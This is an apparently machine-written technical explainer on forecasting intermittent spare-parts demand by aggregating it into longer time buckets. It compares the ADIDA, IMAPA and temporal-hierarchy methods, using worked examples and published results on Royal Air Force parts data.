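| Series and period | Mean total | Zeros | ADI | CV² of sizes | Class | Standard deviation relative to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1 month | 1.5 | 70% | 3.33 | 0.16 | intermittent | 1.69 |
| A, 4 months | 6 | 24% | 1.316 | 0.30 | smooth | 0.85 |
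| A, 12 months | 18 | 1% | 1.01 | 0.22 | smooth | 0.49 |
| B, 1 month | 1.5 | 70% | 3.33 | 1.00 | lumpy | 2.38 |
| B, 4 months | 6 | 24% | 1.316 | 0.84 | erratic | 1.19 |
| B, 12 months | 18 | 1% | 1.01 | 0.45 | smooth | 0.69 |

The ADI is the same for both series at every period length because it depends only on p. With four-month periods, it is just below the cut-off of 1.32, so both series leave the classes with many zeros.

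### Classes change faster than difficulty

Series B is classified as smooth when its orders are added up by year, but the standard deviation of its yearly totals is 69% of their mean. For the earlier smooth series, which has an order every month, the standard deviation of monthly demand is 40% of the mean. Series B would have to be added up over three years to reach 40%, and Series A over 18 months.

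Adding up demand can also raise the CV² of sizes, which in Series A goes from 0.16 for single months to a peak of 0.31 for five-month totals. Each nonzero month has a single order, but 46% of nonzero four-month totals combine two or more, so the totals vary more than the orders do. *Another look at estimators for intermittent demand* (Petropoulos, Kourentzes and Nikolopoulos, 2016) describes aggregation as a way to reduce the variance of the intervals so that the forecaster can concentrate on the sizes. In Series A, much of that variance reappears in the sizes. Uncertainty about how many orders will arrive accounts for 81% of the variance of yearly totals, the same share as for a single month.

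Class names can be misleading once demand is added up over longer periods. A typical Royal Air Force part has no demand in 90% of months and a CV² of 0.46, which makes it intermittent. If demand is independent from month to month, 28% of its years have no demand, and its yearly totals have an ADI of 1.39 and a CV² of 0.53. The part is then classed as lumpy, supposedly the hardest class, even though its standard deviation has fallen from 3.7 to 1.1 times mean demand.

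Real data agree fairly well with the formula for zeros. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos (2020), in *Elucidate structure in intermittent demand series*, added up seven years of monthly demand for 5,000 of these parts. On average, 89.8% of the months were empty, and 11.8% of the parts had demand in every year. A part with a 10.2% chance of demand in each independent month would have demand in all seven years 10.5% of the time. (The 2015 comparison of Croston's method and SBA on these parts, described earlier, counted 1,627 parts without empty years, almost three times as many, so it must have used a different span or counting rule.)

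Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos also report that the CV of the non-zero demands drops in yearly totals. According to the formula, this happens for parts whose order sizes vary widely. For a part with no demand in 90% of periods, the CV² falls only if it starts above about 0.65, and otherwise it rises.

### What autocorrelation does to a total

Autocorrelation changes how much a total varies, as the seven-month totals of Series A showed. If the autocorrelation is r at lag 1 and fades geometrically, the variance of a k-month total is the monthly variance times

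k + 2 × [(k − 1)r + (k − 2)r² + … + r^(k−1)]

If the correlation between demand in months j apart is r^j and r = 0.5, the variance of a four-month total is 4 + 3 + 1 + 0.25 = 8.25 times the monthly variance. The standard deviation relative to the mean falls to √8.25 / 4 = 0.72 of its monthly value, compared with 0.5 for independent months. If r = −0.5, the variance of the total is only 1.75 times the monthly variance, and the relative standard deviation falls to 0.33 of its monthly value.

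Neighbouring totals are also less correlated than neighbouring months, because most pairs of months across the two totals are too far apart to be closely related. The covariance of neighbouring totals is the monthly variance times r × (1 + r + … + r^(k−1))², which is 1.76 times the monthly variance in the example with r = 0.5. Dividing by the variance of a total, 8.25 times the monthly variance, gives an autocorrelation of 0.21. More than half of the covariance comes from pairs of months at most two months apart.

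| Monthly autocorrelation | Relative standard deviation, 4 months | Autocorrelation, 4 months | Relative standard deviation, 12 months | Autocorrelation, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | −0.11 | 0.18 | −0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

The relative standard deviations in the table are fractions of the monthly value. If Series A had an autocorrelation of 0.5, its four-month totals would have a standard deviation of 1.22 times their mean. Simply dividing the monthly figure by √4 would give 0.85.

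*To aggregate or not to aggregate* (Rostami-Tabar, Babai and Syntetos, 2021) gives formulas for a broader family of series, in which the lag-1 autocorrelation can differ from φ and then shrinks by a factor of φ with each further month. For totals over k months, the autocorrelation shrinks by φ^k with each further total. With φ = 0.5 and four-month totals, that factor is about 0.06, so almost no autocorrelation is left at the second lag. *Rediscovering Bottom-Up* (Neubauer and Filzmoser, 2024) describes the same fading for models with longer memories.

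Sparse series can't benefit much from negative autocorrelation, because demand is never below zero and so the lag-1 autocorrelation can't be lower than −1/V. The limit is −0.35 for Series A, −0.18 for Series B and about −0.07 for the typical Air Force part. Even if Series A never had orders in two successive months, the relative standard deviation of its four-month totals would be 0.39 times the monthly value, not 0.33.

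### The target has changed

For independent demand, the relative error of a total is lower only because a total is easier to forecast, not because the forecasting has improved. Suppose a forecaster has 24 months of Series A and wants the total for the next four. They could average the 24 months and multiply by four, or add the months up into six four-month totals and average those. Both methods divide total past demand by six, so they always give the same forecast.

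The four-month forecast has a smaller error relative to mean demand than the single-month forecast because it doesn't matter in which of the four months an order arrives. The error floor doubles from 2.54 to 5.08 units, but mean demand rises fourfold, from 1.5 to 6.

Splitting the forecast total back into months gives the same monthly error as before. A forecast of 6 units for four months becomes 1.5 for each month, which is the original monthly forecast. Even knowing the total exactly would help little. Dividing it equally among its k months would give a monthly error variance of (1 − 1/k) times the variance of demand. For Series A, that would lower the monthly RMSE from 2.54 to 2.20 with four-month totals and to 2.43 with yearly ones.

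Petropoulos, Kourentzes and Nikolopoulos point out that a forecaster who doesn't split the total back into shorter periods is forecasting how many units customers will buy over a set time, not how many they will buy in each period. They also consider the reverse, in which a supplier who ships only full pallets can fix the quantity and forecast how many periods customers will take to buy it. Adding up over quantity evens out the demand sizes but leaves the timing uncertain.

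When demand has no autocorrelation, adding it up can improve an exponential smoothing forecast by weighting the months better, but a forecaster can do that without adding anything up. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues calculated that adding up such demand lowers the mean squared error by as much as 13%. They used exponential smoothing for every forecast, started it from the first observation and chose the best smoothing constant in each case. With 24 months of data and 12-month totals, their formulas give a mean squared error of 20.6 times the monthly variance for smoothed monthly data and 18 times for smoothed totals, a gain of 12%. The best smoothing constant weights the two yearly totals equally, so the forecast is the same as twelve times the plain average of the 24 months, which also has an error of 18.

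When demand is autocorrelated, adding it up before forecasting loses information. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, the best linear forecast of a four-month total from the monthly record explains 11% of the total's variance. The best forecast from past totals explains 5%, because a total doesn't show whether its demand came in the first month or the last, and the last month is the most useful for predicting the next total. For Series A, the RMSE would be 6.90 units with the monthly record and 7.12 with the totals.

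Grigoryeva and Ortega (2012), in *Finite sample forecasting with estimated temporally aggregated linear processes*, restate a general theorem that if the forecaster knows the process, a forecast of the total from fine-grained data never has a larger mean squared error than one from past totals. Having to estimate the process makes forecasts from totals look worse, because there are fewer totals to estimate from. They also propose a hybrid method that estimates the model on the fine-grained data and then forecasts from the totals. In some of their examples, it has a slightly smaller error than using fine-grained data throughout.

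Neubauer and Filzmoser reach a similar conclusion by studying how best to combine forecasts made from totals with forecasts for the shorter periods. For a series in which each value depends on the one before, they prove that the best combination gives the forecast from totals a weight of zero and adds up the short-period forecasts. This result requires the right model for the short periods. In their simulations, adding up the short-period forecasts worked much less well when the model left out part of the dependence on earlier values.

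### What becomes easier to see

A forecaster rarely has the right model for a record that is mostly zeros, and longer periods can reveal a pattern that is hard to see in monthly data. In the earlier version of Series A with a busy and a quiet half of the year, the season explains 16% of the variance of monthly demand. It explains 52% of the variance of half-yearly totals, which average 15 units in the busy half and 3 in the quiet one. The share rises because the difference between the halves grows in proportion to the number of months added up, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

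Half-yearly totals also reveal the seasonal pattern sooner. The monthly autocorrelation at lag 12 needs more than 13 years of data to stand out from chance, while the half-yearly autocorrelation of −0.52 at lag 1 stands out after about seven. However, a forecaster who suspected a busy and a quiet half of the year could find the same difference in the monthly data by comparing the monthly averages of the two halves.

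*Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (2021) notes that trend and seasonality in shop sales may only appear when sales are added up over longer periods, so it measures every feature of the sales series by day, week and month.

Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos looked for trends and seasonality in the Air Force parts. They added up each part's demand over periods of up to a year. For each resulting series with a share of zeros below a set threshold, a program chose between exponential smoothing models with and without a trend or a season. The program found a trend or season in about 20% of the parts when the threshold was 10% zeros, in just over 40% when it was 20% or 30%, and in more than half when it was 40%.

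Some of these patterns are probably due to chance. The longest periods leave as few as five data points, all yearly totals, at the start of the test. The share of parts with a pattern also rose with the number of times the program repeated its choice. At the 10% threshold, it was 19.4% with 13 repetitions, 21.0% with 19 and 21.6% with 22. This suggests that a part was counted as having a pattern if the program chose a trend or season even once. A comparison with random series of the same length would show how many patterns to expect by chance, but the paper doesn't include one.

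Spectral predictability, a score that summarizes all the autocorrelations, also rises for individual products when daily sales are added up by week. For the Walmart data, Wang, Klee and Roos report an average of 0.25 by day and 0.26 by week, and conclude that weekly totals make products significantly more forecastable. The rise is small compared with the standard deviation across products, which is 0.08 by day. Weekly series are also only a seventh as long, and shortening a random series tends to raise its score. For product categories, the score fell from 0.36 to 0.34, perhaps because weekly totals erase the difference between weekdays and weekends.

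### What gets lost

Adding demand up over longer periods leaves fewer observations. Petropoulos and Kourentzes give the example of 48 months, which make 16 quarterly totals. With five-month periods, the same data make only nine totals, and the forecaster has to discard three months. *An aggregate-disaggregate intermittent demand approach (ADIDA) to forecasting* (2011), which proposed the method, warned that having fewer observations could mean losing useful information.

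Adding demand up over longer periods obscures autocorrelation more than the other two signals. Over 84 months, a monthly autocorrelation of 0.5 is far outside the band of ±0.21 expected by chance. Grouping the same months into four-month totals leaves 21 values with an autocorrelation of 0.21, well within their band of ±0.43. An analyst who looked only at the totals would conclude that demand was not autocorrelated.

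Overlapping periods are a partial remedy. The forecaster starts a new four-month total every month instead of every four months, so 24 months give 21 totals instead of six. Boylan and Babai, in *On the performance of overlapping and nonoverlapping temporal demand aggregation approaches*, found a clear advantage for overlapping totals unless the record is short. However, overlapping totals are no use for measuring autocorrelation, because two successive four-month totals share three months and so have a correlation of 0.75 even if demand is completely random. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues note that the first and last months of the record enter fewer totals than the rest. This is a drawback when demand is changing, because the last months are then the most informative.

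Longer periods also make forecasts slower to react to change. The demand in a yearly total is on average about six months old when the year ends, and almost eighteen months old just before the next total is available. If a part starts to go out of use in February, a planner who works with calendar years won't see a full year of lower demand for almost two years. Spithourakis and colleagues simulated a steady upward trend and forecast it by repeating the latest total. The error grew rapidly as the periods became longer, because each forecast lagged further behind the trend.

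Seasonal patterns can disappear or change their length. If the half-years in the seasonal example started three months later, each would contain three busy and three quiet months, and the season would vanish from the totals. Spithourakis and colleagues show that when demand has a twelve-month cycle, adding it up over periods longer than six months can produce a false season. In eight-month totals, for example, a yearly cycle looks like one that repeats every two years. They recommend removing the season from the fine-grained record before adding it up, then putting it back after the forecast. This is difficult for sparse products because their season is hard to estimate from the monthly record.

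## Does forecasting at a coarser time grain improve accuracy in practice?

If demand is independent from month to month, summing it into longer periods before forecasting adds no information. It may still improve accuracy, because forecasters' records are short, their methods are simple and their smoothing constants are often guesses. Tests have found small gains for some methods, almost none for others, and losses when demand is strongly autocorrelated.

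### Three ways to use longer periods

The twelve-month record from the first section has demands of 0, 2, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 and 1. If new stock takes two months to arrive and the planner reviews stock every month, each order has to cover three months.

Nikolopoulos, Syntetos and colleagues (2011), in *An Aggregate–Disaggregate Intermittent Demand Approach*, proposed the method now called ADIDA, after the initials of that title. It has three steps:

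1. Add demand up over longer periods, called buckets. A common choice is the lead time plus one review period, here three months. The totals are 2, 10, 3 and 1.
2. Forecast the next total with any method. Exponential smoothing with α = 0.5, starting from the first total, moves from 2 to 6, then 4.5, then 2.75.
3. Split the forecast back into months, usually in equal parts. This gives 0.92 units a month.

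A planner who only needs the three-month total can stop after the second step. Smoothing the monthly record with the same α would give 0.73 units a month, because half the weight would fall on the last month instead of being spread over the last three.

IMAPA (the intermittent multiple aggregation prediction algorithm) repeats the ADIDA steps for several bucket lengths and averages the results, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose one length. In the example, monthly buckets give a forecast of 0.73 units a month, quarterly buckets 0.92, half-yearly buckets 1.33 and the single yearly bucket also 1.33, for an average of 1.08. Ebrahim and colleagues credit the method to Petropoulos and Kourentzes, who used every bucket length from one month to twelve.

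Temporal hierarchies also use several grains, but the final forecasts have to add up. In the example they don't yet: the monthly forecasts imply 8.7 units for the coming year, while the yearly forecast is 16. Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting with Temporal Hierarchies*, argue that such disagreements lead to badly aligned decisions, as when a factory plans production for a stable market while its directors invest for a boom. Their method, called reconciliation, adjusts all the forecasts by as little as possible until they agree. In its simplest form it chooses the monthly forecasts that minimise

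sum over all buckets of (original forecast − total of the monthly forecasts)² / k

where k is the number of months in the bucket. Dividing by k gives less weight to errors in long buckets, which are naturally larger. For monthly data they use buckets of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 months, since each of these divides the year evenly.

If the forecasts at every grain are flat, reconciling them gives the plain average of the monthly rates, so the hierarchy gives the same 1.08 units a month as IMAPA. The two methods differ only when the forecasts at some grain have a trend or seasonality. For example, if the half-yearly forecasts are 12 units for the first half of the coming year and 4 for the second, and the other forecasts are flat, the reconciled forecasts for the two halves are 7.8 and 5.1 units. The difference between the halves shrinks to a third of its original size because the monthly and quarterly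 forecasts have no seasonality.

All these examples use non-overlapping buckets, which share no months. With overlapping buckets, a new k-month bucket starts every month, so a record of N months gives N − k + 1 totals, which is ten here instead of four.

### Tests on the Royal Air Force parts

Nikolopoulos and colleagues tested ADIDA on the 5,000 monthly records of Royal Air Force parts. Buckets of eight or nine months gave the best accuracy, depending on the forecasting method. That is close to the typical gap between orders, which is 8.3 months for the parts that Petropoulos and Kourentzes later used. But the eight-month figure comes from looking back at which bucket had worked, which a planner can't know in advance.

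Petropoulos and Kourentzes gave ADIDA this hindsight and compared it with forecasts from monthly data and with averages over all twelve bucket lengths. They used six years of data to forecast each month of the seventh. They fixed α at 0.1 for Croston's method and SBA, and used a program to fit it for SES. The table gives the mean squared error relative to squared mean demand, and the bias as a percentage of each part's past mean.

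| Method | Error: monthly | Error: 8 months | Error: average of 1–12 | Bias: monthly | Bias: 8 months | Bias: average of 1–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last period's demand | 77.53 | 67.27 | 67.55 | −13% | +12% | +9% |
| Average of last six periods | 67.97 | 65.86 | 65.94 | +12% | +13% | +12% |
| SES | 66.14 | 66.03 | 65.93 | +16% | +19% | +18% |
| Croston | 65.82 | 65.81 | 65.80 | +23% | +20% | +20% |
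| SBA | 65.80 | 65.79 | 65.79 | +18% | +14% | +15% |

Longer time buckets help most with methods that otherwise use very little history. Repeating the last month's demand uses one month of data, and repeating the last eight-month total uses eight. A six-period average uses six months of data with monthly buckets and 48 months with eight-month buckets. Across these four forecasts, the error falls as the history gets longer, from 77.53 with one month to 67.97 with six, 67.27 with eight and 65.86 with 48. The forecaster could have had the same improvement by averaging more months. Croston's method and SBA with α = 0.1 already average over most of the record, and longer buckets improve their squared error by about 0.02%.

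Their bias does fall, by three to four percentage points, and the formulas from the section on cut-offs explain most of that. For a part with a typical gap of 8.3 months, 88% of months are empty, but only about 36% of eight-month totals are. Croston's upward bias therefore shrinks from 4.6% of mean demand to 1.9%. SBA still cuts the forecast by its fixed 5%, so it would forecast about 3% too little if demand were constant. This helps on these parts because demand was lower in the test year than before, but it would have made the forecast worse if demand had been rising.

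Averaging the forecasts from all twelve bucket lengths was about as accurate as using the eight-month bucket, which was chosen with hindsight. This is the best argument for IMAPA, because nobody knows how to choose the bucket length in advance. Petropoulos and Kourentzes found the same pattern when they shortened the history to three years and when they forecast three months ahead.

Averaging monthly forecasts from different methods didn't help. For instance, the average of SES, Croston's method and SBA had a larger squared error than either Croston's method or SBA alone. Petropoulos and Kourentzes explain that averaging helps when some forecasts are too high and others too low. With sparse demand, the methods all forecast a similar small amount, so they are all too high in months without orders and too low in months with them.

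### Trends and seasons at coarse grains

A coarse grain could help more if it showed a trend or season that the monthly data hide. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos tested this on the same 5,000 parts with a temporal hierarchy. At grains where the share of zeros was below a threshold, they used the program described earlier to look for trends and seasons and make the forecast, and at all other grains they used TSB. They compared this with TSB on the monthly data alone. Over the last two years of the record, they moved the start of the forecast forward one month at a time and forecast total demand for the next 3, 6 or 12 months.

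The table shows the results for twelve-month totals. Negative numbers mean that the hierarchy had lower errors than TSB.

| Threshold for zeros | Parts with a trend or season | RMSE | Size of bias | Pinball loss, 90% | Pinball loss, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | −1.5% | −0.6% | −0.7% | −0.6% |
| 20% | 40% | −1.1% | −1.4% | −0.7% | −1.1% |
| 30% | 40% | −1.0% | −1.2% | −0.8% | −1.3% |
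| 40% | 50% | −0.4% | −2.1% | −1.1% | −2.0% |

The hierarchy was better in every cell, but by at most 2%. It had the lower RMSE for about 55% of parts with a threshold of 10%, and for about half of parts with a threshold of 40%.

The gain in RMSE falls from 1.5% to 0.4% as the program finds more trends and seasons, though it should rise if they were real. The bias and the high quantiles do improve, so the extra models may capture something. Still, Chin and colleagues ran four tests for yearly seasonality and found it in at most 2.4% of the Air Force parts. Their tests used monthly data, where a season is hard to detect, and did not look for trends, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos also point to a simpler source of gains that needs no trend or season. Averaging several estimates of the level of demand reduces the damage when one model is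 wrong.

They also used the pinball losses as evidence on stock. They relied on earlier work showing that a lower loss translates directly into better stock performance under ideal conditions, with customers waiting for delayed parts, and did not simulate a warehouse themselves. A loss 1% to 2% lower is worth having for expensive aircraft parts if it takes only extra computing time. The comparison would be more convincing with a second benchmark, such as the past record, which did as well as any model on these parts in the tests by Damato and colleagues.

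*Intermittent Demand Forecasting for Inventory Control*, a master's thesis by Chau (2020), simulated stock using data from a US distributor of fasteners, where more than 70% of the 150,000 products have intermittent demand. When the company needed high service levels, forecasts from lead-time buckets gave better service for the money tied up in stock than forecasts without them. According to Petropoulos and Kourentzes, a 2012 study by Babai, Ali and Nikolopoulos similarly found that ADIDA raised service levels at lower cost.

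### When autocorrelation favours the original grain

Rostami-Tabar and colleagues asked when forecasts from totals are more accurate than forecasts from the original data if demand is autocorrelated and the record is short. They derived the mean squared error of forecasts of total demand over the next 2, 7 or 12 months, made by smoothing the monthly record, non-overlapping totals or overlapping totals. Each total covered the same number of months as the forecast. They varied the record length from 24 to 500 months.

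| Autocorrelation of monthly demand | Overlapping totals | Non-overlapping totals |
|---|---|---|
| Negative at all lags | error up to 34% lower | error up to 32% lower |
| Alternating between positive and negative | up to 31% lower | up to 30% lower |
| Zero | up to 13% lower | up to 13% lower |
| Positive at all lags | higher | higher |

Overlapping totals have their clearest advantage over non-overlapping ones in short records, where non-overlapping buckets leave few values. The two perform equally well as the record grows, and beyond about 250 months, more history hardly improves any of the three approaches. Aggregation also helps more when the period to forecast is longer.

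The way exponential smoothing starts explains much of this. The forecast begins at the first observation, which keeps a large weight for years if the best smoothing constant is small. A total over several months is a steadier starting point than a single month. But when demand has strong positive autocorrelation, the latest month is the best guide to the next one, and a total mixes it with older months that matter less.

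The advice to use the original data whenever autocorrelation is positive goes too far, though. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues averaged the errors over all the series in each category before comparing the three approaches, so the series with the largest errors, where autocorrelation is close to 1, dominate the result. In a single case calculated from their formulas, the advantage of non-overlapping totals shrinks gradually as autocorrelation rises. With 24 months of data, a twelve-month forecast and an autocorrelation that fades geometrically, the totals give an error 10% lower than monthly data if the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.1, 2% lower if it is 0.5, and 8% higher if it is 0.8.

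Sparse demand is rarely autocorrelated strongly enough for the choice of time grain to make a large difference, because zeros and uneven demand sizes weaken positive autocorrelation and rule out strongly negative values. Such products therefore cannot achieve the gains of over 30%. They can mostly achieve only the gain of up to 13% for independent demand, which a plain average of the months also achieves.

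Rostami-Tabar and colleagues also tested their results on 5,092 real monthly series from the M4 competition, each at least 320 months long. Nearly all had strong positive autocorrelation, and smoothing the original data gave more accurate forecasts than using overlapping or non-overlapping totals at every record length and bucket length. Non-overlapping yearly totals did especially badly with 108 months of history or less, which leaves at most nine values. They acknowledge that this confirms only one row of the table.

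Neubauer and Filzmoser report that, in simulations by Athanasopoulos and colleagues, reconciling forecasts across all time grains was better than adding up the fine-grained forecasts only when the forecaster had the wrong model. Part of the benefit of a coarser grain is therefore that it reduces the error caused by a bad model.

### A result that points the other way

On the spare-parts contract studied by Chin and colleagues, smoothing the monthly data beat temporal aggregation for 70% to 88% of the parts. ADIDA ranked 37th of 38 methods on accuracy. The study differs in several important ways from the tests on the Air Force parts, which it seems to contradict directly.

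The error measure probably explains most of it. Chin and colleagues used absolute error, which favours forecasts close to zero, especially when the test period contains no demand. Ranking methods by the share of parts on which they win adds to the effect, because a narrow win in a test period without demand counts as much as a large loss when an order arrives.

The ranking of methods on the Air Force data depends heavily on the error measure. Repeating the last month's demand had the largest squared error in the table above, at 77.53. But it had the lowest absolute error of any method Petropoulos and Kourentzes tried, at 1.51 times mean demand against 1.66 or more for the others, because it forecasts zero for most parts. For the sparsest contract parts, the best moving average was this same forecast.

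The data also differ, because many contract parts had sudden changes in the level of demand, and any method that averages a long history reacts slowly to them. ADIDA's forecasts for a sample of the parts exceeded demand by a total of 8.5 units per part over twelve months, about the same as Croston's method. Forecasting too high raises the error, but it also raises the stock, and ADIDA filled the most orders of the eight methods compared earlier.

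The bucket length could matter, but Chin and colleagues don't state which one they used. The Air Force test used the best bucket length for that collection, so it shows ADIDA at its best.

Differences in forecast horizon can't explain why the studies disagree. In calculations by Rostami-Tabar and colleagues, aggregating demand into longer periods helps more at longer horizons. Chin and colleagues scored forecasts of a six-month total, while Petropoulos and Kourentzes scored single months and found small gains. On horizon alone, Chin and colleagues should have found larger gains.

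In tests by Ebrahim and colleagues on Series A, a simulation without any of these complications, ADIDA had an RMSSE of 0.700 to 0.753, almost the same as the error from forecasting with the past mean. Its bias was also small.

The evidence suggests that a coarser time grain improves forecasts from methods that use too little history, and that averaging forecasts from several grains gives some protection against a poor model. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos say that using a single coarser grain is less reliable than using a hierarchy, and that forecasts from the original data are often better.

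### Choosing a grain

Before choosing a time grain, a forecaster needs to know what period the decision covers. A planner with a six-month lead time and a monthly review needs the total for seven months, whatever the grain of the data. A shop that restocks every night needs tomorrow's demand, and a monthly total would hide the difference between Saturdays and Mondays. Someone negotiating a yearly contract with a supplier needs the yearly total.

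The grain of the data used to estimate that total is a separate choice. If the monthly record shows little autocorrelation, seven times the monthly average is as good a mean forecast as any, and summing the months into longer buckets first changes nothing. If autocorrelation is strongly positive, the monthly record is the better basis. If the right model is unclear, averaging forecasts made at several grains is a reasonable default, as long as the longest bucket is short enough to leave a handful of totals. Petropoulos and Kourentzes stopped at twelve months with six years of data, which left six totals.

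Totals over the decision period are more useful for estimating the spread of demand than its mean. A planner who calculates the spread of a seven-month total from monthly data usually assumes that months are independent, which makes the estimate too small if autocorrelation is positive. Totals taken directly from the record already include the effect of autocorrelation. Seven years of data give only 12 non-overlapping seven-month totals, so an estimate of the 90% quantile would depend on the one or two highest. Overlapping totals use the record more fully and give 78, but neighbouring totals share most of their months, so they hold much less information than 78 independent ones. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues cite a study by Porras and Dekker at a Dutch petrochemical complex in which overlapping totals led to better stock control than bootstrapping or a Poisson distribution.

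A temporal hierarchy is worth the extra work when several people plan from the same record, even if it barely improves accuracy. For example, the warehouse's monthly forecasts then add up to the total the buyer uses for the yearly contract.

Planners testing grains on their own products should score every candidate on the same total. Yearly forecasts have lower error relative to their mean than monthly ones, so scoring each grain on its own periods makes the longest one look best. For the seven-month planner, this means comparing the squared error and bias of the seven-month total. A two-year test contains only three separate seven-month periods per product, so the result means little for a single product and has to be pooled across hundreds.
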